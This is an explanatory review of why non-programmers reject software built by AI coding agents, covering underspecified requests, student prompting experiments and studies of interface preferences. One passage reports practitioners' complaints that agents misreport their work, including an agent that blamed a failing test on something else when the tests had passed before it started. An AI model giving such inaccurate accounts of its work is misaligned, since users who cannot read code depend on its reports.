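# How non-experts build software with AI coding assistants, and why unstated requirements lead to rejected results

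## What users leave unsaid when they ask for software

People who cannot program can now get a working web page or app by describing it to an AI system in a sentence or two of ordinary language. They often reject the result because, although it runs, it is not what they wanted. Much of the trouble starts with the request, which specifies only a few of the many choices involved in any program and leaves the AI system to make the rest.

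Coding agents and app builders both create software from a user's request. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. An app builder, such as Lovable, does much the same for people who want a finished app and aren't interested in the code.

### Vibe coding and who does it

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase "vibe coding" in a social media post on 2 February 2025. He described accepting every change the tool proposed, no longer reading the changes, and pasting error messages back in without comment. Sarkar and Drosos (2025) take this post as their starting point in *Vibe coding*. The phrase spread before people agreed on what it meant. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining vibe coding*, uses it in the narrow sense, defined by the absence of line-by-line review.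 For *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) studied 134 Reddit and LinkedIn discussions and interviewed 11 practitioners. They also found a broad sense that covers any use of a language model to turn ordinary language into code. The definition in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), falls between the two. It requires "minimal review" and includes both professionals and non-developers.

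The dispute hardly matters for a non-expert, meaning a person who cannot read the generated code well enough to check it. A professional who vibe codes in the narrow sense chooses not to read the code, but a non-expert has to judge the program by running it. Sarkar and Drosos concluded from videos of vibe coding sessions that the practice still requires programming expertise, but everyone in their sample had that expertise.

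A user who doesn't know how to program may still have domain expertise, meaning they know the program's subject very well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

The number of non-programmers who build software with these tools is hard to estimate from company announcements. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put Codex at more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about 20 percent of them knowledge workers rather than developers, or roughly a million people. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports a 137-fold rise since August 2025 among non-developers on personal accounts. But not all of these people are building software. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues,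 2026), the paper behind the growth figure, classifies users by the kind of request they make most often, so a lawyer who spends the month having Codex build an app counts as a developer, and an engineer who mostly drafts memos with it counts as a knowledge worker. The paper also reports that fewer than 1 percent of people active on personal ChatGPT or Codex accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3 percent on organizational accounts.

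App-building services attract different users. Lovable reports that 80 percent of the people building on its service describe their roles as non-technical. Stan (2026) notes in *Lovable* that nobody has audited the company's data, and the builders include founders and designers, some of whom can presumably read code.

### One sentence, ten open decisions

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant types "make me a page where customers can book a table" and nothing more. The request is underspecified because many different programs would satisfy it, but she would accept only some of them. The code has to do something when a customer presses the button, so the model chooses a default for each decision she left open. The defaults in the table below are invented but ordinary, and the last column shows who finally settles each decision, if anyone does.

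| Open decision | A plausible default | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest party | Eight people | The owner, perhaps only when a party of twelve cannot book |
| Bookable days and hours | Every day, noon to ten | The owner, if she tries a day when she is closed |
| How long a party keeps its table | Two hours | The owner, after a few busy evenings |
| Two customers wanting the last table | The page accepts both | The model, until a crowded Saturday |
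| Instant confirmation or staff approval | Instant | The owner, on her first test booking |
| Cancellations and changes | By telephone | The owner, when a customer first complains |
| Details the customer must give | Name, email, telephone | The owner, on reading the form, within privacy law |
| Who can see the list of bookings | Anyone with the link | The model, because the customer's page gives no sign of it |
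| How staff learn of a booking | They open a list | The staff, after missing one |
| Layout, colors and wording | One plain column | The owner, at first sight |

The owner notices perhaps half of these while trying out the page. She notices the others only after she has accepted it, and she may never consider who can see the booking list unless something goes wrong.

In most sessions, users make more of the decisions than this. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a classifier that listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Most rows in the table are planning decisions, so an owner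 who stops after one sentence has handed over decisions that people usually make themselves. She can still make some of them later. A typical session had about four turns, and some of that 70 percent may be decisions that users made after seeing a first attempt. But where Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with an average of about 10, so it had done more by the time the user could object.

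Good defaults help less than one might expect. Say that each of the ten suits the owner with probability 0.9, and that the ten are independent of one another. The chance that all of them suit her is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about two times in three something on the page will be wrong. If she states five of the decisions and the model follows her, only five remain to chance:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

To reach 0.9 overall without her saying anything more, each default would have to suit her about 99 percent of the time.

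The 0.9 chance for each default is an assumption, and so is the independence of the defaults. Most of the defaults will probably suit a typical restaurant, while many will probably be wrong for an unusual one, such as a supper club with one long table. If all ten were always right or wrong together, the chance of a wholly suitable page would be 0.9. The real chance is probably between 0.35 and 0.9.

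The calculation also assumes that the owner will accept no misses, which is the less realistic assumption. If she can accept one wrong default out of ten, her chance of an acceptable page rises from 0.35 to 0.74, and if she also states five of the decisions, it rises to 0.92. People do accept misses. Some are trivial, some take one more prompt to fix, and a page with an ugly button may still be better than answering the telephone during dinner. *Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) describes a much larger case from the early 1980s. Users of a planned information system had asked in surveys for a one-second response time, and the contractor TRW and its government customer wrote a response time of under one second into the contract. Meeting it would have pushed the cost to nearly $100 million. They then built a prototype and found that four seconds would satisfy users 90 percent of the time, which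 allowed a design costing $30 million.

TRW's case is also evidence against the simplest remedy, stating more requirements at the start, because the one-second rule was explicit and still a mistake. Owners also tolerate some of the defaults in the table more than others. An owner may not mind the wrong shade of green, but she would accept a public list of her customers' telephone numbers only if she had not seen it.

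### Two older diagnoses

Computer scientists argued about programming in ordinary language long before language models could write code. Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, attacked the hope that machines would be easier to use if people could instruct them in their native languages. He argued that changing the interface between person and machine can add work for both, rather than just shift it from one to the other, because communicating across the interface is itself work. He also considered formal notation a privilege, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. For him, the naturalness of our native language amounted to the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as difficult to build as to use. They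 did take decades to build, and people still disagree about how difficult they are to use.

Dijkstra's complaint only partly fits the booking page. Nothing in the owner's sentence is nonsense, and a formal language would not have reminded her to mention her opening days. A programmer working in Python can forget about double bookings too. But the machines Dijkstra knew followed their instructions exactly, including obvious mistakes, while a coding agent fills gaps in the instructions with something reasonable. The owner then receives a finished page with no sign that her request left anything out.

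Barry Boehm, a software engineer at TRW, traced the difficulty to how well users know what they want. At first, programmers wrote some code and then fixed it. Boehm (1988), in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, recalls that even well-designed software from those days often matched users' needs so poorly that they rejected it outright or paid to have it redone. The natural response was to write the requirements down first, but for interactive programs this led projects to produce elaborate specifications of user interfaces that nobody yet understood, and then large amounts of unusable code. Boehm thought it better to grow a program in small increments when users could say only "I'll know it when I see it". By 2000 the phrase had an acronym, IKIWISI, and he reported that users generally gave this answer when developers asked them to specify the screen layout of a new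 decision-support system.

People were rejecting software that met its description well before AI wrote any of it. But a non-expert building software with AI now has no analyst to notice the problem.

### Why a requirement goes unsaid

Users sometimes leave a requirement implicit, meaning that the result must meet it but the request does not state it. "I'll know it when I see it" describes more than one such situation, but not all of them. A rough classification gives four reasons why a requirement stays implicit, and two can apply to the same requirement.

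Users may leave out a requirement because it seems obvious to them. The owner of a restaurant that has been closed on Mondays for years may not think to mention it when asking for a booking page, because everyone who works there already knows. Domain expertise can make this worse, since the better someone knows a job, the less of it seems worth mentioning. It can also help, as it did with Anthropic's accountant, who knew the rules and stated them.

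Or she may be unable to put what she wants into words. She wants the page to feel like her dining room and would recognize the right one immediately, but she can describe it only as "warm" and "a bit old-fashioned." Practitioners told Pimenova and colleagues that conveying intent to a model is hard because ordinary language is imprecise, and that it can be hardest for newcomers to software. Fawzy and colleagues cite an earlier study by Feldman and Anderson in which people without programming training had trouble stating their intent and checking the result. The experienced programmers whom Sarkar and Drosos watched could mix vague instructions with detailed technical ones, but the owner can give only vague ones.

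Users sometimes leave a requirement unsaid because they haven't formed it yet. A restaurant owner might have no opinion about requiring staff approval for bookings until the software automatically confirms a party of eight for a night when her cook is away. A software engineering textbook, in its section on *Requirements change*, treats this as normal in large systems, where requirements are bound to be incomplete because people's understanding of the problem keeps changing during development. Researchers have since observed people forming preferences as they looked at generated interfaces. An owner who can picture what she wants but can't describe it will say the same thing as an owner who has no picture, but they need different help. The first may only need to share a link to a page she likes, while the second needs something to react to.

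Last, she may not know that there is a decision to make. Two customers can press the button in the same second, and a list of bookings can be open to anyone who guesses its web address. These problems come from how software works, so she could think carefully about her restaurant and still not discover them. Asking her whether she wants anything else will not help.

Users sometimes leave out a detail because they have no preference about it. One engineer told Pimenova and colleagues that vibe coding meant "ceding a lot of decision-making authority to the agent", and found this rather intoxicating because programming normally demands so many decisions. If a user would accept any shade of green, the assistant can't choose a wrong one. But a one-sentence request looks the same whether the user doesn't care about a detail or forgot to mention it.

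### One complaint, three possible faults

A requirements textbook, in a chapter called *Risk reduction through prototyping*, describes a hypothetical development team that guesses at the right software and hears from users, "Nope, that's not right; try again." Users of coding agents object in much the same words, which do not identify what is wrong.

The complaint "it lets people book on Mondays" can have different causes. If the owner never mentioned Mondays and the model made every day bookable by default, the cause is an unstated requirement. If she wrote "we are closed on Mondays" and the model built a page without the rule, the cause is a stated requirement that the model failed to implement. If the code contains the rule but works out the day of the week in the wrong time zone, and so accepts some Monday bookings, the cause is an ordinary bug.

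A more detailed initial request would help with Mondays, which she had not mentioned, but not with the time zone. For the other decisions, it would help only to the extent that the model follows instructions. The earlier figure of 0.59 holds only if the model always does so. If it followed each of the five stated decisions with probability 0.98, the chance of a fully suitable page would drop to about 0.53.

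A restaurant owner can recognize an unstated requirement by rereading her request. To tell an ignored instruction from a bug, someone has to read the code or rely on the agent's account of it, and practitioners complained to Pimenova and colleagues that agents describe their past actions inaccurately. One engineer recalled an agent reporting that every test had passed except one, and that the failure was not its fault. He knew that the tests had worked before the agent started, but the restaurant owner would have had no way to know.

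Anthropic's measure of sessions that ran into trouble combines errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and expressions of dissatisfaction, so researchers cannot tell from the total how much of the trouble came from things users had left unsaid.

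## Student experiments on which descriptions produce the right program

An outsider cannot list everything the restaurant owner's request for a booking page left out, because only she knows what she wanted, and even she may not fully know. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a program in advance and asking every participant to get a model to build it. They can then compare each description with the known target and see which omissions mattered.

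### Describing an app without seeing its code

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 university students in Zurich explore a working web app and then prompt Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce it or add features to it. Students used a chat window beside a preview of the program, a layout similar to those in commercial app builders. The platform hid the code and blurred the text that streamed past while the model was writing. Students tried each version, asked for changes, and could return to an earlier version if a change made things worse. All of them had taken an introductory programming course, but they had to judge the program as a non-expert does, by running it.

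The students received no written specification of the app. If they had, they could have pasted it into the chat, and the experiment would have measured copying.

In a pilot with ten students, some left features out of their descriptions only because they hadn't noticed them in the working sample app they were trying to reproduce. The researchers then added a banner that counted the features a student had tried. In the main study, students had tried every feature before 297 of the 300 submissions. The researchers had also built the sample apps with the same tool the students used, so they knew that suitable prompts could produce them.

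heise's *What makes good vibe coders?* lists three tasks: rebuilding a meal planner, adding features to an app for organizing university courses, and rebuilding an abstract app with no recognizable purpose. A panel of eight people with vibe coding experience came up with the ideas for the meal planner and the course app. The researchers designed the abstract app and gave it obvious behavior but meaningless labels.

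The experiment used meaningless labels to take away the model's defaults. The words "meal planner" imply a list of meals and some way of assigning them to days, so a student who forgets to mention one of these may get it anyway. They imply much less about the particular planner in the experiment, which put together a weekend of meals within a budget and nutritional limits. With meaningless labels, the model has hardly anything to go on beyond the student's description of each feature.

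One of the researchers graded every core feature on a four-step scale from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations", without knowing whose app it was. The students knew that colors, dimensions and visual style did not count.

The design also removes two of the four reasons people leave requirements unstated. The students did not have to form a preference, because they had the finished app in front of them, and they could discover its visible features by clicking. They still had to work out which facts the model needed and put them into words. The restaurant owner has no finished page to look at, so her task is probably harder.

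### Which students came closest

The average score was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the students had been using the app shortly before. If the four grades are evenly spaced, that score is about a third of the way from "below expectations" to "meets expectations". Some of the shortfall came from several students running out of time when they were close to a correct solution.

Students did best at extending the course app (0.55), followed by rebuilding the meal planner (0.46) and the unlabelled app (0.34). We would expect this order if familiar labels fill gaps in a description. But the course task asked for additions rather than a whole app, and the two rebuilt apps differed in more than their labels, so the labels may explain only part of the gap between 0.46 and 0.34.

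Each student also took a 25-minute computer science test written in pseudocode, a code-like notation not tied to any programming language. They also wrote a short essay explaining a technical concept to an educated adult who did not know the field, and took a 12-minute test of general reasoning. Later, a member of the expert panel graded their prompts without seeing the resulting apps. The table shows how each measure correlated with the average app score.

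| Measure | Correlation with app score | After controlling for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science test | .39 | .28 |
| Essay | .29 | .19 |
| General reasoning test | .35 | |
| Quality of the prompts | .48 | |
| How often the student uses language models | −.26 | |

A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The computer science test accounts for about 15 percent of the variation between students, and the test and the essay together account for about 21 percent. Most of the variation therefore came from other factors, including luck and imprecise grading.

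The last column deals with an obvious objection, that students who reason well tend to do well on every test. A partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that runs through a third measure. For computer science, the ingredients are its correlation with the app score (.386), its correlation with reasoning (.417), and the correlation between reasoning and the app score (.352):

(.386 − .417 × .352) / √((1 − .417²)(1 − .352²)) ≈ .28

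The same calculation for the essay gives .19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.01 to .39. These data are consistent with writing having an effect as large as that of computer science, or no effect once reasoning is taken into account. The reasoning test was also the least reliable of the three, so even after controlling for it, both figures probably still partly reflect general ability.

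Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why computer science knowledge might help people who cannot see the code. Students may learn to break a problem into parts, which is useful when describing a program, or they may learn vocabulary that improves their prompts. An earlier experiment, described below, makes the vocabulary explanation less likely. Thorgeirsson and colleagues' evidence is correlational, because nobody assigned students to learn computer science or to avoid it. Every participant had completed an introductory course, so the study compares people who knew some programming with people who knew more, and it doesn't show how someone with no training would have done.

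Students who said they used language models more often tended to build worse apps and write worse essays (a correlation of −.28 for essays), though their computer science scores were no different. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that frequent use might weaken people's writing, or that weak writers might turn to the models more often, but they cannot tell which explanation is right. They had not planned this analysis, and students estimated their own usage on a five-point scale. Still, the result counts against the hope that people will learn to describe software just by chatting with a model a lot.

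### Writing skill and the unlabelled app

Essay scores correlated .24 with scores on the unlabelled app, .25 with scores on the course app and .15 with scores on the meal planner. This contradicted the researchers' prediction, made before the experiment, that writing skill would matter most for the unlabelled app, where the model could contribute the least.

With 100 students, each of these figures has a standard error of about .10, so even the difference between .15 and .25 could easily be chance. The experiment might have missed a modest effect of the kind the researchers expected. Or the familiar labels may have given the model less information than the researchers assumed. A model may include a list of meals in any meal planner, but the grade also depended on how this app totalled protein and compared it with a target, which students had to explain whatever the app was called.

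The prompts themselves give a better idea of what writing skill was doing. The expert graded them on coherence, on clarity of instruction and on whether their complexity suited the task, reading all of a student's prompts for a task as one unit. These grades correlated more strongly with the app scores than any of the tests did. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between essays and apps ran through the prompts. They expressed every measure in standard deviations, a common unit for how far a score lies from the average:

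- A student whose essay scored one unit higher tended to have prompts that scored 0.35 units higher.
- Between students with equal essay scores, prompts that scored one unit higher went with apps that scored 0.43 units higher.
- The path through the prompts is therefore 0.35 × 0.43 ≈ 0.15.

The total association between essays and apps was 0.29, so the path through the prompts makes up about 52 percent of it. The remaining 0.14 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

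This is consistent with the idea that good writers write good prompts and good prompts produce good apps, but it doesn't prove it. A failing app could also have lowered the grade for the prompts, because the expert read each sequence of prompts to the end. A student whose app keeps failing will send more corrections, some of them hasty, which may make the sequence look less coherent. The grade also didn't measure how many of the app's features the student had mentioned. A prompt can include everything important without being clear or well organized, and vice versa.

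### Adding a fact or changing the words

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, had already tried to separate what a description contains from how it is phrased. They used 1,749 prompts written in early 2023 by 80 students who had each taken exactly one programming course. The tasks were much smaller than a web app. A student saw a function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result, with three to five examples of inputs and correct results. The student then described in plain English what the function should do. A model, code-davinci-002, wrote the code from the description and the names of the function and its inputs, without the examples. The platform ran the code on the examples, and the student could then revise the description or give up.

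One task was to calculate a grocery bill from a list of items, each with a quantity and a price, and a sales tax rate. In one example, the customer buys six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50, and the tax is 7 percent:

6 × 0.99 + 1 × 1.49 + 2 × 3.50 = 14.43

14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401

The correct result in the example was 15.44. One student described everything accurately except the rounding, and the code failed. After seeing the failed example, the student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the next version passed. In the other two examples, the exact answer had no more than two decimals, so a student who looked only at those could easily have missed the rounding rule.

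A student whom the researchers call S23 made four attempts at the same task.

| Attempt | What S23 changed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First description | Multiplying price by quantity; rounding |
| 2 | A trivial rewording | The same two facts |
| 3 | More detail about the list, which was already clear | The same two facts |
| 4 | Added the multiplication | Rounding |

After the third attempt, the code failed in a way that S23 had already seen. The fourth attempt made progress and lacked only the rounding rule, but S23 gave up there. Many other students succeeded from the same point by adding that rule.

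To find out how typical this was, experienced programming teachers listed the facts that a good description of each task should contain. The grocery bill task had eight. They then marked which facts each student included, added or dropped across 303 sequences of prompts. Students' last prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time when they contained every fact, compared with 40 percent when at least one was missing. The 40 percent overstates how well incomplete descriptions work, because some of those successes came from prompts that just listed the expected answers, and in others the function's name supplied the missing fact.

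Students often got stuck in loops, where editing a description led back to a failure they had already seen. Sequences of edits that contained a loop eventually succeeded 30 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the other sequences. Three quarters of the edits inside loops only rewrote what was already there, and more than half of those rewrites did not change the level of detail. Among the 44 sequences that escaped a loop, 13 did so by adding a new fact and 20 by adding detail to an existing one, while only 7 did so through a trivial edit.

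A revision adds information if it rules out some program that the earlier request allowed. For example, "Round to two decimal places" rules out every program that returns 15.4401. Rewording a request still allows the same programs, even if the new sentence reads better. By this test, adding detail to an existing fact usually adds information too, although Lucchetti and colleagues discuss it alongside rewording.

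Students in earlier studies had often blamed their own vocabulary. Lucchetti and colleagues tested this by changing only the technical terms in 953 of the prompts. They replaced "integer" with "whole number", for instance, or a student's loose term with the standard one, and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model write 200 programs for each prompt. Correcting the students' terms did not reliably improve the results. Some loose terms did lower the success rate, mostly where they changed the meaning. Calling a list a "set" lowered it because a set is a different kind of data in programming. Using "print" instead of "return" also lowered it, because printing an answer displays it without passing it back to the rest of the program.

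The evidence about wording is causal, since the researchers changed one word and nothing else. The evidence about missing facts is weaker. Students who remember every fact may also be better at describing programs in other ways, and the teachers based their lists partly on successful prompts, so it is less surprising that those prompts matched the lists. The sequences strengthen the evidence because they show the same student failing before adding a fact and succeeding after adding it.

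Adding more text to a description also does not always help. One student, describing a function that adds up the masses of planets, mentioned that the planets' names began with a capital letter. The model used the capital letter to identify planets, and the code worked once the student deleted the remark. Another student's description contained every necessary fact, but the function's input was also called "planets", and the model confused the input with the planets themselves.

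Lucchetti and colleagues' results may well be compatible with the Zurich finding that the writing quality of prompts was the best predictor of success, although the title of their paper seems to conflict with it. Swapping "integer" for "whole number" does not test how well a prompt is organized or how clear its instructions are, which the Zurich expert graded. Students who organize their prompts well may also leave out fewer facts, but nobody counted the facts in the Zurich prompts.

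### What changes with stronger models

Those 80 students used a model that is now very old. Lucchetti and colleagues reran the prompts on Llama 3.1 in 2024 and found that they were still difficult for the model, but the students had written them in response to the older model's mistakes. With a newer model, the students would have seen different failures and made different corrections.

A stronger model should help most where the description was sufficient and the model misread it, as with the planets. It may also guess more of the missing facts. Grocery bills normally stop at two decimal places, so a good model might round without instruction. Another student task was to translate a sentence word by word using a dictionary, writing "UNK" for any missing word. Even a very capable model could not infer that the user wanted "UNK" rather than a blank or a question mark. With better models, users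 should therefore need to state fewer facts, but they would still need to state the arbitrary ones, which are often particular to them.

The Zurich experiment used a much stronger model than the 2023 one and its students still averaged 0.45, but they were describing whole apps under time pressure, so the scores are a poor measure of how much the models had improved. Thorgeirsson and colleagues summarize two other experiments from 2025. In one, Pickering and colleagues had people explain how to transform inputs into outputs, both to a language model and to another human. People with a programming background did modestly better, but communication style, such as a generous use of examples, mattered more than expertise. An example such as "15.4401 should become 15.44" can supply a fact the writer would not have thought to state as a rule. In the other, Chen and colleagues found that grammatical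 errors, and even phrasing an instruction as a question, significantly reduced models' performance on coding tasks. The form of a description can therefore still matter, even if correcting its technical terms does little.

In *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, Alenezi (2026) uses the finding about missing facts from Lucchetti and colleagues to argue that courses should teach specification explicitly, and adds that prompt templates and vocabulary drills will not produce the skill. Alenezi may be right about vocabulary, but Lucchetti and colleagues did not test any teaching method. A template with the question "Should the result be rounded?" might have been exactly what S23 needed.

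### What advanced students say when something breaks

People do much of the describing after the first version exists. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), 19 students at a North American university thought aloud as they spent an hour building a personal budget app with Replit, a commercial app builder. Nine were taking an introductory programming course and ten an advanced software engineering course. Six of the advanced students had done internships. Unlike the Zurich participants, the students had a written brief, which asked for an app that let a user set a monthly budget, divide it into categories, enter expenses and compare spending with the plan. They could also look at the code.

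About 64 percent of the recorded actions were interactions with the running app, and 7 percent involved reading or editing code or error logs. Of the 377 prompts, 61 percent were attempts to fix something, so the wording of a complaint matters at least as much as the wording of the original request.

The researchers sorted these repair prompts by whether they contained an error message, the steps that had led to the failure, a reference to particular code, or some other useful detail. They labelled a prompt "low context" if it had none of these, such as "It's still not working" or "The buttons appear but they don't work at all". Low-context prompts made up an average of 29 percent of the introductory students' prompts and 8 percent of the advanced students'. The introductory students varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so some of them hardly ever wrote such prompts.

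Seven of the ten advanced students also referred to the code at least once, compared with one of the nine beginners. One advanced student named the page component where an error had occurred, quoted the error message, and asked for the month to default to the current one. A non-expert could not have found the faulty component but could have copied the error message, and asking for the current month required no programming knowledge.

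Four of the 19 students responded to a confusing failure by restarting the whole project, three of them mainly to simplify their requests. One felt that the original prompt had asked Replit to do too many things, which made it hard to tell what had gone wrong. Another restarted to request one task at a time. Students making smaller requests still have to supply the same facts eventually, but they can check each one before adding the next.

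Neither group tested its apps thoroughly. Around 92 percent of interactions with the running app were ordinary uses, and 2 percent involved unusual or invalid inputs, such as a negative expense or an empty field. Geng and colleagues think many students never tried such inputs because basic features kept breaking. A requirement that concerns only unusual cases could therefore stay missing without anyone noticing, just as two of the three grocery examples would not have revealed the rounding rule.

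This was a small study of volunteers at one university, and the researchers counted actions without timing them. They also didn't grade the finished apps, so the study doesn't show whether prompts with more context led to better repairs. The grocery bill example suggests that this depends on whether the context includes the missing fact. If the restaurant owner writes "the calendar is broken", the model has to infer what she means. If she writes "I just booked a table for next Monday, and we're closed on Mondays", she has described the failure and supplied the requirement missing from her original request, without needing to know anything about code.

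## Why people reject generated interfaces they did not describe

The Zurich experiment did not evaluate visual style, but a restaurant owner notices colors and layout before she presses any buttons, and her one-sentence request mentioned neither. The omission matters because people like different pages, so even a good default would not suit many of them.

### Twenty people and the same 600 pairs

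*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) measured how much people agree about generated screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated four versions of a phone screen from each of 100 written descriptions. This gave six pairs per description, or 600 in total, and 20 people judged every pair. They had to choose one screen as better or much better, without the option of a tie. All of them had some background in design, from a single university course to a job that involved it.

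On average, two participants chose the same screen 62.4 percent of the time. Two people tossing coins would match about 50 percent of the time, so the researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. It is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here it works out as

(0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.25

so the participants were about a quarter of the way from tossing coins to complete agreement.

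People's preferences matched the majority's choice about 70 percent of the time. The rate was 66.9 percent for mild preferences ("better"), which made up about three quarters of the total, and 77.7 percent for strong ones ("much better"). A model that always produced the more popular version would still leave about six of these 20 people preferring the other one.

Participants who preferred another version might still have accepted the page they had, since most of the preferences were mild. But it's hard to know how mild, because people used the scale so differently. One participant chose the milder option 6 percent of the time and another 99.5 percent.

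Agreement also depended on the type of screen. It was highest for forms, at about 72 percent, followed by lists, phone dialers and search screens at 66 to 68 percent. It was lowest for terms-and-conditions pages, cameras, media players and login screens, at 54 to 57 percent. The low agreement on login screens is odd, because Peng and colleagues had given the login screen as an example of a design with little room for variation. The 100 descriptions covered 20 types, or only about five per type, so the exact order probably means little. Still, a booking page is mostly a form, so a default is more likely to please the restaurant owner than if she wanted a media player.

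Thirteen of the participants later explained their choices on the 106 pairs that had split the group most evenly. They could change their answers but kept 92.7 percent of them, which suggests that carelessness did not cause most of the disagreement, although seeing their earlier choices probably made them easier to keep. In their explanations, they repeatedly mentioned how many images a screen had, whether it was easy to read or visually polished, whether it was simple or complete, and whether it was light or dark.

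People differed both in what they preferred and in what they cared about. Two participants liked images, but one usually justified choices by how readable a screen was and the other by how polished it looked. Another two liked images and polish, but one wanted simple screens and the other wanted complete ones. Any of the four could have truthfully asked a model to "use plenty of photos", but a model that did so could still have disappointed each of them for a different reason.

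To see whether these leanings carried over from one screen to another, the researchers repeatedly split the descriptions into two random halves and compared each person's explanations in both. People were very consistent in how they balanced readability against polish (a typical correlation of .92) and simplicity against completeness (.84). They were less consistent about images (.68) and light or dark colors (.53), though the color figure typically came from only seven people who had mentioned the subject often enough. At least some of a person's tastes therefore seem stable enough to learn.

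### Learning a newcomer's taste from eight choices

Peng and colleagues built a program that learns a new user's taste from choices between pairs of screens. It describes the new user as a mixture of earlier participants whose choices it already has. At first, every earlier participant has the same weight. Each time the new user chooses a screen, the program multiplies each earlier participant's weight by the probability that this person would have made the same choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

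Suppose there are only two earlier participants, Ana and Ben, who both start with a weight of 0.5. The newcomer sees a dark screen beside a light one. Ana would choose the dark one with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.3. If the newcomer chooses the dark screen, the new weights are

Ana: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, or 0.73 after rescaling

Ben: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 0.27 after rescaling

If Ana and Ben had both been 80 percent likely to choose the dark screen, the newcomer's answer would have left the weights at 0.5. The program therefore picks the pair whose answer should concentrate the weights the most. It measures concentration using entropy, which is high when many people have similar weights and low when a few people have most of the weight. Each pair depends on the previous answers, so different newcomers see different pairs.

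After eight choices, which take two or three minutes, the program can compare screens that nobody has judged. It finds the 100 pairs in its records that look most like the new pair and combines the earlier participants' votes on them. Similar-looking pairs count for more, and so do people with higher weights. A strong preference for the left screen counts as 2, a mild one as 1, and preferences for the right screen count as −1 or −2. If Ana strongly preferred the left screen in the similar pairs and Ben mildly preferred the right, the score is

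0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × (−1) ≈ 1.2

It is positive, so the program predicts that the newcomer will prefer the left screen.

Each of the 20 participants served in turn as the newcomer in the test. The program predicted 62.05 percent of their choices correctly, compared with 59.80 percent for the best alternative method and 56.78 percent for GPT-5.2 given the same eight choices. The program was already right 61.12 percent of the time before the newcomer had answered anything, so the eight choices added less than one percentage point. The rest of its accuracy came from data on other people's preferences.

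Predictions that are right 62 percent of the time may still be useful when a program can choose from many candidate pages. In a second test, 12 new people described in their own words the kinds of interface they usually liked, typically in about 28 words, and then made their eight choices. Next, they compared pages that GPT-5.2 had generated for 20 new requests, without knowing which method had produced each page.

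| How the system produced the page | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| From the request alone | 41.25% |
| From the request and the user's written preferences | 47.5% |
| As above, with GPT-5.2 picking the best of 16 pages by the written preferences | 50.9% |
| As above, with the program picking the best of the same 16 pages | 60.35% |

The last two methods differed only in how they picked a page, and they picked the same one in 23 of 240 cases. The program did better overall, although it was ahead on only 12 of the 20 requests. All 16 pages were made using the user's written preferences, so the result supports adding choices to a description but doesn't show that choices could replace it.

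Peng and colleagues credit the eight choices for the improvement, but their experiment cannot establish this because it did not test a version of the program that used the earlier participants' votes and ignored the newcomer's answers. Such a version had been nearly as accurate in the first test, so the program may have won largely because it had learned what looks good from 20 people with some design training, and GPT-5.2 was worse at judging this.

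The written preferences did not always predict what people chose. Some people who said they liked minimal interfaces chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier, and some who asked for expressive screens rejected those with weak contrast. Their descriptions were probably sincere, but a phrase like "clean and simple" doesn't specify how much information someone will give up for simplicity, and people may not know until they see a particular page. Other screens presented no such conflict. When a restaurant finder had nothing to show, everyone who compared the two versions preferred the one with clearer navigation and stronger contrast.

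### Changes that people want but do not request

Peng's participants always had two screens to compare, whereas a person using an app builder usually gets only one and has to realize without help that it could have been different.

In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed finished interfaces to ten people. Claude had generated the interfaces in advance, for learning about credit scores, drafting a cover letter, and planning an event on a budget. The researchers asked participants what they would keep, change or prefer instead. Participants could point at the screen or draw on it. They proposed 332 changes, or about 33 each.

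The largest group, 123 requests, was about how something behaved. For instance, one person wanted to type in their own values and see the result. Another 58 requests were about how the interface represented information, 52 about how densely it presented things, 42 about form and 23 about emphasis. The remaining 34 were about whether a component should exist.

Three people objected to the same pie chart of the event budget. One wanted to open a slice and find another pie chart inside. Another wanted a plain list, because "what to buy matters, not percentages". The third did not need the chart in any form because the proportions did not matter to him. No single default would have satisfied all three, and a model could not have known from the complaint "I don't like the chart" which change to make.

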